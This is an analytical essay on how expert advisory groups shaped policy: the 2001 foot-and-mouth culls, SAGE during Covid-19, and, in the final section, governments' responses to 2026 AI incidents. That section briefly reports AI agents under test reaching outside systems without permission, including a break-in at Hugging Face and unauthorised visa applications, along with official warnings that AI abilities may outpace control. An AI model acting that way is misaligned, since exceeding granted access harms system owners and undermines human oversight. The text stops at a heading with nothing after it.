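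Culling healthy animals on neighbouring farms can help too, because it leaves fewer farms for the virus to spread to. When the Imperial team published its results in April, it favoured slaughter within 24 hours, followed by a cull of all livestock within 1.5 kilometres, according to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*.

### What the veterinarians said was missing

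Donaldson and Kitching accepted the 24-hour rule because quick killing on infected farms had worked in earlier outbreaks. They were "vehemently opposed" to the 48-hour rule for neighbouring farms, partly because it ignored which animals a farm kept. Cattle, pigs and sheep give off very different amounts of virus and are infected by different doses. In a model without species, a neighbouring farm with 100 sheep is no safer than one with 100 cattle, which leads to killing both herds.

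Donaldson also objected that in the model the virus infected a whole herd at once, with every animal giving off as much virus as it could until slaughter. A real infection takes time to work through a herd, and this difference could determine whether the adjoining-farm cull was needed at all. If the same invented farm, which infects 1.5 others in six days, instead becomes steadily more infectious from zero as more of the herd falls ill, more than half of the spread happens in the last two days. Killing the herd two days sooner then cuts the number of farms it infects from 1.5 to 0.67, the same result as before, without culling the neighbouring farms.

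Because the team fitted its model to the real spread between farms, a crude picture of the herd needn't spoil the forecast of how fast cases would rise. But the government was also using the model to choose between slaughter rules, and the timing of infectiousness matters a great deal for that choice. One modeller, whom Donaldson quotes, later called the first Imperial model "necessarily a crude approximation".

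Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, added that the models behind the cull relied on data from dissimilar epidemics and on inaccurate figures for the livestock population. Britain's previous big epidemic, in 1967, was a poor guide to 2001 because it mostly affected cattle and spread largely through the air, whereas the 2001 strain travelled mainly with sheep and infected animals gave off much less virus.

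Later modellers dealt with the species problem. In the version that Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, used, the rate at which farm *i* infects farm *j* is in essence:

(susceptibility of *j*'s animals) × (infectiousness of *i*'s animals) × K(distance)

Each bracket adds up the farm's cattle and sheep, weighting each species differently, and K depends on the distance between the farms. The totals can rise more or less than proportionally with herd size, depending on which fits the data. If the case for culling adjoining farms had depended entirely on ignoring the differences between species, it should have disappeared in this model.

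### When the epidemic turned

Mansley and colleagues' main argument was that stamping out and the movement ban had brought the spread under control seven days before the adjoining-farm cull began. Donaldson dates the start of the cull to 29 March and the national peak of infection to 21 March at the latest. Tildesley and colleagues date the official start to 27 March, which is still after that peak.

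Confirmed cases peaked later, at 49 a day around the end of March. On 11 April King told a press conference that the epidemic had flattened out, and Davis wrote that the epidemiologists' strategy appeared to be working. But animals take days to show signs after catching the virus, so many of the cases at the peak must have come from infections before the cull. The vets are probably right that the cull didn't turn the epidemic around.

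It is harder to say what did. The army reached Devon on 19 March and Cumbria on 21 March. The government's COBR emergency meetings and a separate cull of sheep within three kilometres of infected farms both began on 22 March, and on 24 March vets started killing suspected herds without waiting for confirmation. Mansley and colleagues argue that the three-kilometre cull also came too late to matter, and that blood tests on the culled sheep found infection in only one flock.

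The epidemic continued long after its peak. Vets had confirmed 479 cases when COBR opened, about a quarter of the eventual total, and the last case didn't appear until 30 September. The adjoining-farm cull could have shortened this long decline even if it didn't start it. Mansley and colleagues attribute the end of the epidemic to tighter movement rules and better hygiene on farms, but dates alone can't show how long the decline would have lasted without the cull.

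### Epidemics without the cull

Researchers have simulated epidemics without the cull to estimate its effect. Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson of the Imperial team published one such analysis in Nature in October 2001, this time taking account of species and the number of animals on each farm. They concluded that culling beyond the infected farms had been essential to the degree of control achieved, and that applying the best measures rigorously from the start would have made the epidemic much smaller. They were assessing a policy their own team had proposed, and they didn't consider that officials might have been culling animals on the wrong neighbouring farms.

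Tildesley and colleagues did consider it, keeping the other culls at their 2001 levels and varying only the treatment of adjoining farms. The table gives their averages, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Farms lost" counts every farm that lost livestock to the disease or to a cull.

| Policy | Farms lost | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Actual epidemic | 10,598 | 220 |
| No adjoining-farm cull | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 (229–529) |
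| Lowest-risk adjoining farms culled | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 (142–345) |
| Adjoining farms culled at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 (138–325) |
| All adjoining farms culled | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 (127–309) |
| No adjoining-farm cull, but 24/48-hour targets met | 11,894 (8,758–14,590) | 314 (148–341) |
| All adjoining farms culled, 24/48-hour targets met | 7,468 (5,815–9,211) | 181 (102–296) |

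Tildesley and colleagues place the real policy between the random and lowest-risk rows, which means it saved about 1,700 to 2,700 farms on average. Officials rarely met the 24-hour and 48-hour targets, and they never culled all the adjoining farms. They also tended to pick small farms and sheep, although farms with many cattle were the most dangerous. In the model, this poor selection led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 more farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. Officials may have selected this way partly because the government exempted some cattle from the cull starting on 26 April.

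The estimated saving is much less certain than it looks from the averages. The actual loss of 10,598 farms lies well within the interval for an epidemic with no adjoining-farm cull, so Britain might have lost no more farms without that cull. The evidence on duration is a little stronger, because the real epidemic was shorter than the lower end of the interval for an epidemic without the cull.

Donaldson and Kitching wanted fast slaughter without the adjoining-farm cull, so the row with the targets met is closer to their position than the one with slow slaughter. In that row, the average number of farms lost is about 1,300 higher than in the real epidemic, and the real epidemic falls inside both intervals. It is unclear whether vets could have met the targets, but Donaldson argues that the adjoining-farm cull took scarce vets away from more urgent work. If so, they might have come closer to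 the targets without it.

The University of Warwick gives a much higher figure, saying that more than three times as many farms would have suffered if officials had culled only infected farms. That scenario also leaves out the culls of farms known to have had contact with the disease, which were part of traditional stamping out and had the vets' support, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the disputed policy. In the Tildesley simulations, closer to a quarter more farms would have suffered without that policy.

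The simulations all take their transmission rates from the 2001 epidemic, during which farmers were also becoming more careful about hygiene. Simulations that don't allow for this could overstate the effect of the cull by including some of the benefit of better hygiene.

Neither side is independent of the dispute. Keeling and Woolhouse, who co-wrote the 2009 study, had modelled the epidemic for the government in 2001, and Donaldson co-wrote the 2011 paper. The Royal Society's *Infectious Disease in Livestock Inquiry Follow-Up Review* (2004) cited early analyses that credited strict hygiene and fast culling of infected farms and their known contacts. Honhold was lead author on those analyses and also co-wrote the 2011 paper.

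### Was the group lopsided?

Three claims about the Science Group could each be true without the others, though they are easy to confuse: that the group was lopsided, that its advice resulted from this, and that the advice was wrong.

There is good evidence that the group was lopsided at the start. It had four modelling teams but only two specialists on the virus, and the government's own explanation for adding practising vets implies that the group had lacked something. The imbalance is unsurprising, because Krebs had wanted to know how big the epidemic would get, which is a question for modellers, and he knew many of them through his old department at Oxford. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, who had sat on the inquiry into BSE, a fatal cattle disease, complained in The Independent's *Whitehall 'failed to learn from BSE crisis'* that several epidemiologists had simply "gathered a few names" with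 Krebs.

The imbalance was more in the kind of work the advisers did than in their discipline, since Woolhouse was a veterinary epidemiologist as well as a modeller. More Pirbright scientists would not have fully corrected it. They knew the virus far better than the modellers did, but a vet working in Cumbria would have known how many herds a team could kill in a day and which farmers kept sheep miles from the farmhouse. After Chernobyl, officials had made mistakes in the same county because they lacked that kind of local knowledge.

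### Did the advice follow from the membership?

This claim is weaker, partly because King announced the policy three days before the Science Group first met, so the group can't have come up with it. If membership mattered, it was mainly that of Krebs's meeting on 21 March. The Science Group could still have talked King out of the policy before the cull began, and a group with more people like Donaldson might have tried harder.

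Large culls of healthy animals weren't only the modellers' idea. A ministry advised by its own vets decided to kill 700,000 sheep on about 2,000 farms in the three-kilometre cull. The government approved that cull on 15 March, before the modellers had presented anything. Donaldson himself says that the adjoining-farm cull was the only new method based on mathematical modelling.

The modellers didn't always favour slaughter. Early on, the group considered vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria before they went out to spring pasture. According to Donaldson, modellers and vets agreed unanimously that the cattle should be vaccinated and allowed to live. The mix of members therefore made no visible difference to the advice on this question. The National Farmers' Union and the food industry resisted, and the government dropped the idea.

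The narrower claim is more plausible. Only a model could have produced the rule of culling on every adjoining farm within 48 hours, whatever animals it kept, and the two people who knew most about the virus opposed it. If they had had more influence in the group, it would probably have asked vets to judge each neighbouring farm separately. The government moved in that direction in late April, when it allowed exemptions and more local discretion. The practising vets may have contributed to this change, but Hewitt did not say in the answer when they joined.

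### Was the advice wrong?

On the evening of 21 March, Roy Anderson, who led the Imperial team, told the BBC that the infection wouldn't peak for many weeks. If a later analysis is right, it had already peaked or was peaking that day. Ferguson's forecast of 1,000 cases a day is harder to judge because it assumed that policy wouldn't change, and policy did change. But the spread seems to have slowed before the change he recommended.

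Nobody could have seen this on 21 March, when most of the latest infections had not yet produced visible signs. Advisers who feared exponential growth had a reasonable argument for doing too much instead of too little. In the 2009 simulations, culling adjoining farms in a Norfolk outbreak leads to the loss of one extra farm on average, while not culling them in Cumbria leads to the loss of about 3,200. This argument is persuasive if the loss of farms' livestock is the only harm that counts. It leaves out the extra carcasses, the vets' time and the anger of farmers whose healthy animals officials had killed, which made it harder to get cooperation the next time.

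On the evidence so far, the adjoining-farm cull came too late to start the epidemic's decline but probably shortened the epidemic somewhat. It is unclear whether the cull saved farms overall. The model used to justify it was wrong about herds and species, but results from later models that included species still supported the cull, so the vets' objection doesn't prove that the policy failed. Officials and farmers sent more than six million animals to slaughter during the epidemic, over four million to control the disease and over two million on welfare grounds. The National Audit Office put the cost at more than £3 billion to the public sector and £5 billion to the private sector. Most of the slaughter and cost would have occurred with or without the adjoining-farm cull.

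### What the inquiries recommended

The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry thought the culls of healthy animals, though unpopular, had helped to control the disease, but it was more critical of how the government had found its advisers. Outside scientists became involved early only because Krebs stepped in, and the inquiry recommended that the agriculture department's chief scientist keep "a properly constituted standing committee" ready for emergencies. Britain already had standing expert committees on many subjects, including the risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth, but not on animal disease. The inquiry also said that any future cull of healthy animals should rest on well-informed veterinary as well as scientific advice.

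In its own 2002 inquiry, the Royal Society called modelling essential for preparing for an outbreak and for judging control policies during one. But in a passage that Donaldson quotes, it objected to relying on models built while an outbreak was under way. It asked for a review of what data an epidemic requires, involving everyone likely to work on disease control, including modelling teams. Its committee of 16 was much more mixed than King's first group, and included two practising vets, one of them from Cumbria, a farmer, two people from consumer and food bodies, and a former deputy director at Pirbright. However, the committee had months to work, while King's group had to advise within days.

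By 2004 the department had a science advisory council with a subgroup on epidemic diseases. But the Royal Society still worried about how the department would get independent outside advice during an outbreak, and how that advice would reach decision-makers. After a smaller outbreak in 2007, the Foot and Mouth Review repeated the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's point that policy should rest on the best available science. A standing committee of the kind proposed in 2002 would give vets and modellers time to find the flaws in a model before anyone needs it. However, the recommendation didn't say how many members should be vets, so the committee could still be lopsided.

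## Covid-19: the membership of Britain's emergency science group

When Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, the government already had standing expert committees on epidemic modelling and on new respiratory viruses. It had no such committees for animal disease during the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. But most scientific advice reached ministers through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which has no permanent members. Neil Ferguson and Matt Keeling, who had modelled foot-and-mouth for the government, took part in SAGE, and Mark Woolhouse and Michael Tildesley joined its modelling subgroup. Lawyers for the public inquiry into the pandemic later asked whether the government had relied too heavily on modelling. Vets had made a similar complaint after 2001.

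### How SAGE worked

Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, called a precautionary meeting of SAGE for 22 January 2020 and chaired it and every later meeting. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, was co-chair because this was a health emergency. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's report on decision-making, Hallett (2025) counted 105 meetings by February 2022 and more than 350 scientists who took part in or contributed to SAGE's work. SAGE had usually met for short emergencies, such as an incident at the Toddbrook dam in 2019.

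Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of invitations with SAGE's secretariat. According to Hallett, it included people who had worked on epidemic modelling and other sciences in earlier emergencies such as Ebola. Attendance then changed with the agenda, and some people came only once. Participants debated the science, while observers from government departments could listen, ask questions and report back.

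SAGE's subgroups did much of the detailed work. The modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, grew out of one of the health department's standing committees. The behavioural subgroup, SPI-B, advised on how people would respond to the virus and to restrictions. NERVTAG, which advised on respiratory viruses, worked closely with SAGE but was not formally part of it.

The heads of the subgroups presented their groups' conclusions at SAGE. One participant said in a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that SPI-M-O had often settled a consensus on modelling before SAGE discussed it. This saved time, but virologists and doctors might never hear what the modellers had disagreed about. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that its links with SPI-B were "non-existent initially". That was a weakness, because modellers have to assume how many people will obey a lockdown.

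SAGE recorded its conclusions in short minutes that gave the consensus view and, where possible, the group's confidence in it. Vallance and Whitty often went straight from SAGE to COBR, the government's emergency meeting, and explained the advice.

### Who took part

The government's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups* names 150 people who took part in SAGE itself. By listed employer, 65 came from universities, 60 from government departments and public agencies, 10 from the NHS and 15 from elsewhere, including the Royal Society and the Wellcome Trust. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took part in a personal capacity as a data scientist.

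The list covers the whole period to 2022 and gives neither disciplines nor dates, so it can't show how many virologists or epidemiologists attended in February 2020. Hallett names medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science among the disciplines the chairs brought together at the start. The Government Office for Science's *SAGE Checkpoint Review*, an internal review from the middle of the emergency, found that epidemiologists tended to have a stronger voice in early meetings. It suggested this may have reflected how little anyone knew about the virus.

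The same review reported a consensus that SAGE had a good balance of disciplines. But the review mainly consulted SAGE participants, subgroup heads and departmental chief scientific advisers, who were all already part of the system. Some of them suggested adding economists and sociologists.

The list is still useful for checking claims about who was missing, because a field that doesn't appear in it was probably missing in early 2020 too. But experts from the fields that do appear may have joined too late to affect the first decisions.

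| Field | What the published lists show | Missing in early 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic modelling | 103 people on SPI-M-O, some of them also on SAGE | No |
| Behavioural science | 44 named people on SPI-B and four unnamed | No, a behavioural scientist attended SAGE from its first meeting |
| Local public health | Jim McManus of the Association of Directors of Public Health | Unclear, because the list gives no dates |
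| Care homes | Nobody on SAGE with a care provider as employer | Probably, though a care homes subgroup formed during the first peak |
| Nursing | Nobody on SAGE with a nursing post or nursing organisation | Unclear, because the list rarely gives professions |
| Economics | Nobody on SAGE with an economics post | Probably, because economic advice was outside SAGE's remit |

SAGE heard from local public health at least once, but the lists don't establish whether it heard from nurses. The gap in economics was deliberate. Vallance told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that it was not SAGE's job to advise on the economic effects of restrictions. Ministers could get that advice elsewhere, but the government published SAGE's papers but not the economic advice, so outsiders couldn't compare the two.

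Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, made a different complaint. He told the inquiry that teams from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, and that this made its advice less robust. Of the 103 people on the group's published list, 33, or about a third, worked for one or both institutions. That share may have been higher in early 2020, before the group grew, and a count of names doesn't show who spoke most. Danon worked for a rival team, but he also saw the group from the inside.

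### The timing of the first lockdown

The best-known criticism of SAGE is that its advice helped to delay the lockdown of 23 March 2020. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, told the inquiry in its closing submissions that ministers at the time wanted to protect the most vulnerable people and keep the NHS from collapsing, while leaving the rest of society open. In effect, SAGE had to say which restrictions would slow the virus enough to do this.

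SAGE answered much of that question on 25 February. Drawing on experience in Hong Kong, Wuhan and Singapore, it considered a package of measures with a realistic chance of reducing R, the average number of people each infected person infects, to about 1. An epidemic shrinks when R falls below 1. SAGE warned that the measures would slow the epidemic but not stop it, and that more modelling was unlikely to change its conclusions soon.

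Ministers had a list of measures almost four weeks before the lockdown, but SAGE had not told them to act on it immediately. Vallance later accepted that the group had been "trying to be too precise" about the best moment to act. According to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*, the inquiry concluded that he and other scientists were wrong to advise against early lockdowns.

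In the week before 16 March, SAGE learned that Britain was further into its epidemic than the group had thought. The delay between infections and their appearance in the data was longer than scientists had realised, and hospitals and family doctors were finding more cases than expected. Modellers also received NHS data they had been requesting for some time, which showed that the epidemic would overwhelm critical care without urgent action.

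The prime minister announced voluntary measures on 16 March. Modelling suggested that people had to cut their contacts outside the home by 75% to bring R below 1, but survey data from the next few days pointed to a cut of only about 40%. On 18 March SAGE advised closing schools across the country, and on 23 March the government made staying at home compulsory. Hospital admissions peaked on 2 April, ten days after the lockdown began. If the voluntary measures had been enough, the peak should have come about a week sooner.

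In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement introducing the report, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". She said the evidence suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown. She also thought that earlier voluntary measures might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

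Before the report came out, the Government Office for Science argued in its submissions that most witnesses thought the measures came days late, not weeks, given what scientists knew at the time. It singled out two weaknesses behind the timing of the lockdown: Britain had no testing and contact-tracing system that it could expand quickly, and too little real-time data. Vallance said SAGE had been "flying blind" to a significant extent.

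With more hospital doctors, the group might have noticed sooner that patients were arriving faster than the models implied, but a few doctors' impressions can't replace national figures. People who had managed outbreaks in the field might have objected that nobody could time an intervention precisely with data that arrived late. I think this is the more plausible way a different membership could have helped, though nothing in the record shows that it would have changed the advice.

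More behavioural scientists would not necessarily have helped. Some argued at the time that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too soon, an idea known as "behavioural fatigue". Hallett used the advice on this as an example of poor accountability, because the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams alongside SPI-B and nobody was clearly responsible for the advice.

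By the autumn of 2020, SAGE had more participants, from more disciplines, and much better data. In September it warned that infections were rising rapidly and gave ministers options that included a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. Ministers chose weaker measures and had to impose a second national lockdown on 5 November. Hallett thought a circuit breaker in September could have shortened the second lockdown or perhaps avoided it. Different advisers might have produced earlier advice in the spring, but ministers still acted late in the autumn, when the advice was clear.

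### Testing and care homes

A country can contain a virus by testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating anyone who might be infected, but only while there are few cases. South Korea had built a system for this after outbreaks of SARS and MERS. Britain had no such system on the scale it needed, and couldn't expand testing quickly enough in early 2020.

Ministers and departments asked SAGE scientific questions, such as how the virus spread. According to the Government Office for Science, SAGE's role did not include checking the plans departments were drawing up or putting them into practice. The office had only about 70 staff, while Public Health England, the agency that did the early testing and contact tracing, had more than 5,000.

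SAGE already had people from Public Health England, the agency doing the testing. A laboratory manager could have added how many tests her laboratory could process each day and which supplies would run out first, but the bigger problem was that Britain didn't have enough testing capacity. Hallett contrasted the agency's budget of £287 million for 2019/20 with the £37 billion the government later allocated to NHS Test and Trace. Better advice in February could have started the expansion sooner, but it couldn't have made up for years without the necessary laboratories and staff.

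SAGE did influence one part of testing. Public Health England couldn't supply the data SAGE needed, so Vallance and SAGE pressed for a national infection survey. The Office for National Statistics set one up, and the modellers then had to infer less about the spread of the virus.

The shortage of tests had some of its worst effects in care homes. The Institute for Government notes that about a fifth of all deaths involving Covid between March 2020 and February 2022 happened there. Hospitals discharged patients into the homes when there weren't enough tests for all of them. Political leaders defended the discharges as regrettable but necessary to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. The institute argues that the NHS had a strong, single voice in such decisions, while nobody spoke for the care sector as a whole.

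It is less clear what ministers asked SAGE about the discharges before they happened, so the policy is hard to trace to the group's membership. SAGE set up its care homes subgroup very quickly during the peak weeks. In an internal review, the Government Office for Science reported that there was no formal process for creating subgroups until May 2020, and that their participants came from relevant departments or from the networks of people already on SAGE. It warned that this put breadth of expertise at risk.

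A care home manager on SAGE in early March could have explained how few homes had somewhere to isolate a new arrival. She might have persuaded the group to warn of the danger before anyone asked about it. Ministers would still have had to choose between crowded hospitals and untested discharges, unless they found more tests or other places for the patients. Of the decisions considered here, this one is the most likely to have been affected by the lack of a practitioner, but the evidence is circumstantial. The care sector probably also needed a representative present when ministers made the decision.

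### Groupthink and the scientists' reply

In 2021 the House of Commons health and science committees published a joint report on the early response to Covid-19. They found a degree of groupthink, a tendency to think about the same things in the same way, among ministers and their scientific advisers. They thought it had made Britain less open to approaches that other countries were taking.

In November 2025, Hallett found that SAGE had provided high-quality advice throughout the pandemic and needed no fundamental change, but that there was no "systematic process" for making its experts diverse enough. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE recruited people through existing networks and professional connections, and relied on those who could free up time from their normal jobs. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint people who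 were already "known".

These two findings are compatible, because experts who know each other can give good advice and a better search might still have produced better advice. Hallett said that people from a wider range of backgrounds "might have helped" to challenge orthodox thinking and bring more experience of conditions on the ground, but she didn't identify any specific advice that they would have changed.

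The Government Office for Science rejected the charge of groupthink. It said that SPI-M-O's motto was "tell me why I am wrong", and that participants effectively reviewed each other's work as it came in. Medley said that when one team's estimate of R differed from the rest, the others looked for the reason and often found that the team had used different data or assumptions. If the estimate still seemed scientifically sound, the group took the difference into account when stating its confidence.

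This is a good way to catch one team's mistake. It is less useful when every team has the same gap in its knowledge, as in early March, when none of them knew how far the virus had spread. The office also pointed out that most participants thought the groups were suitably diverse. That is some evidence of diversity, since many of them also described lively arguments, but people who were never invited might have answered differently.

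SAGE's defenders also say that ministers set the questions and took the decisions. In July 2020 the government announced Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that subsidised restaurant meals, without telling Vallance or SAGE beforehand, so a different membership couldn't have improved SAGE's advice on it. The government also didn't ask SAGE for advice in advance on the three-tier system of local restrictions that began in October, though Vallance and Whitty saw the plan shortly before it took effect and warned that its minimum restrictions for the worst-hit areas wouldn't be enough.

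But this defence is only partly right, because SAGE didn't always wait for a question. Vallance had called the first meeting on his own initiative, and much of SPI-M-O's research was unprompted. In October 2020 Angela McLean and John Edmunds wrote a paper on how children spread the virus, though ministers hadn't asked for one. Participants choose such topics partly by what they know and worry about, so membership can still influence which problems SAGE raises.

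The process worked best in early 2021, when ministers asked how to leave the third lockdown safely. They had a clear aim, and scientists had data on hospital admissions and deaths by age. SAGE could explain that officials needed about five weeks between steps to see how infections responded. The improvement seems to have come more from a better question and better data than from new participants.

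### Four governments, four advisory groups

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each used a separate group to adapt SAGE's advice to local conditions, which allows a limited comparison within the United Kingdom.

Scotland's group was narrower in some ways. Its members came through existing networks, and it had no direct expertise in health economics or ethics. It also had trouble reaching decision-makers. Gregor Smith, Scotland's chief medical officer for most of 2020, attended only 8 of its 40 meetings that year. By October 2020 the Welsh group had nine subgroups, including one on social and economic harms, and policy officials joined those that matched their work. Some of its members still thought it lacked diversity and at times had too little challenge.

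Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December 2020, so its broader advisory structure did not lead directly to better results. Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn by imposing strict local measures quickly. Hallett attributed the Welsh result mainly to local restrictions that failed and to the government relaxing its rules too soon.

Northern Ireland shows the danger of depending on one person. Its health department's chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020, and Northern Ireland had no advisory group of its own until he set one up on 27 April.

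This comparison does not isolate the effect of membership, because the nations differ in many ways and all relied heavily on SAGE. But it does not support the idea that a wider range of experts is enough to produce better decisions.

### The register of experts

Hallett recommended that the Government Office for Science keep a register of experts from all four UK nations who are willing to advise in different kinds of emergency. She wanted the office to update it regularly through open calls, so that people could apply before a crisis.

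SAGE's standard procedure already included lists of experts in 2020, so the register is not a new idea. Officials used those lists to find the first participants, but the pandemic soon raised questions that the lists didn't cover. Unlike the lists, an open call could reach competent people whom nobody on SAGE had met.

In March 2026, the UK Government (2026) responded that the office already maintains a register and would refresh its selection methods during the year to include more disciplines, institutions and backgrounds. It described open calls as a "longer-term ambition". The office will consider options ranging from a call covering every risk to smaller calls that fill particular gaps. The government warned that assessing many applications would take staff and money. It also wants a register small enough to use in a crisis, and quick ways to find other people when something unexpected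 happens.

The concern about cost is reasonable, since an open call can draw thousands of applications, as the UN's did for its AI panel, but it applies mainly to a call covering every field. A call for twenty people who have run care homes or testing laboratories would be much cheaper, and the office could hold one without waiting for the larger scheme. The government hasn't committed to a date for either.

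A place on the register also doesn't guarantee that someone will be available. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, told the inquiry that only people who could take substantial time away from work and home could contribute much. SAGE didn't pay participants, though universities could claim money to cover the teaching and administration of staff who gave it enough hours. A care home manager is hardest to spare during a pandemic, and her employer may have nobody to replace her. The Government Office for Science plans to issue guidance by 2027 on when universities, other institutions and private companies might be compensated for such work.

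Experts may also refuse because of the abuse that advisers receive. In a press survey in late 2021, three-quarters of respondents from SAGE and related groups said they had received significant abuse, including death threats in some cases. The office now offers advice on security and wellbeing when it invites people to join the register.

A group can also grow too large for useful discussion. Whitty warned that including "every possible representative group" would have made SAGE "impossibly large" and left less time to challenge the science. Subgroups can include some of these people without enlarging the main group. SPI-B, for example, included a deputy chief constable from Devon and Cornwall Police, who would have known how officers could enforce a rule. A care homes subgroup could include several managers, provided the office has found them before the emergency and one of them can reach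 the main group quickly.

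## The AI incidents of 2026: who advised governments and what they did

Several times in 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without permission. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between May and August, agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Developers have much less control over how criminals use AI than over their own test agents. In November, unidentified people, apparently helped by AI tools, tried to get into the systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP).

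Governments took advice on these events from very different people. President Trump set up a task force of officials, and Britain relied heavily on AISI, its in-house institute. California's governor invited four outsiders, while the United Nations already had its scientific panel. Comparing the four is about the best test AI policy has had of whether who the advisers are changes the advice, though it is a poor one because almost everything else differed too.

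### The United States: four officials with law degrees

In June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, an export-control directive on foreign nationals' access resulted in an 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It isn't clear whose advice led to the directive, so the episode is better evidence of what American law allows than of any adviser's influence.

Trump named the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October ("super intelligence" is his term for AI). The Force coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the count began on 4 October. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

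All four members trained as lawyers, judging by the careers Mint described. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. He also has an engineering degree and was previously a federal prosecutor in New York and chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission and was once Virginia's solicitor general. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former chief business officer of Uber. Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm of Marc Andreessen, who sits on the president's science council.

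Two of the four have worked closer to running systems than their present titles suggest. Michael was senior vice president of field operations at Tellme Networks, and Kupor held senior posts at a web hosting company. These were management jobs, and Kupor had left hosting by 2009, so his experience of it is at least 17 years old. None of the four is an academic researcher, a forecaster or a deployment practitioner.

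The Force can get technical knowledge from other people. Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The Force also decided to ask the president's science council for a report on AI risks, though executives hold nearly all of that council's seats.

The attorney general soon created a Justice Department task force as well, in a memorandum of 13 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes it as the department's main contact with the Force. The FBI and seven other parts of the department each send a representative. The FBI investigates computer break-ins, so its representative may have some of the knowledge that incident responders have. The other seven are mostly offices of prosecutors and litigators, which makes sense for a group that coordinates court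 cases, but the wider structure already had many lawyers.

Clayton said on 17 October that his priorities included a process for companies to report incidents quickly and for agencies to coordinate their responses. MeriTalk reported that the Force was considering making such reports mandatory. He also rejected the idea that a company could escape blame because its agent had acted by itself: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

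After the visa applications came to light, Clayton said, the government immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. This was practical help, but it treated the people running those systems as recipients of Anthropic's expertise. They may also have been able to tell the government how long the false applications had gone unnoticed and what would have exposed them sooner.

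### Britain: the letter from AISI

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave Burnham a much broader warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The four-page letter, which the government lists under the AI Security Institute (2026), is dated 29 November. The government published it the next day, when Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees.

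The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes both passages. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying a Politico report, adds that signs of self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun. If so, a government that waited to observe harm before acting would act too late.

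The directors' main conclusion was that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham read this qualification out to MPs. In his own words, he told them that "we're at the tipping point", which sounds much more certain.

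"Highly uncertain" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, and a minister might reasonably respond differently to each. A forecaster would have pressed the directors for a number, but a number alone isn't enough. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Nobody will be able to score that estimate in time to learn from it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations resist and recover from cyber attacks, made a more useful kind of forecast in November when it said AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

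AISI's knowledge comes mainly from testing. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces Burnham's warning to the institute's research on how long a cyber task AI can complete by itself. AISI first found that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February it found that the doubling time was under five months. That raises growth over a year from almost threefold to more than fivefold. This is good evidence that AI is quickly getting better at cyber tasks, but only indirect evidence that it will soon build its successors without people, which also depends on research judgement, computing power and what companies allow.

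The institute may also have lacked access to Anthropic's latest model, one of the systems it most needed to test. AJ Bell cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld the model from AISI. If this was still true when the directors wrote to Burnham, they had to infer what the model could do from older ones and from whatever the company told them.

### Three company heads

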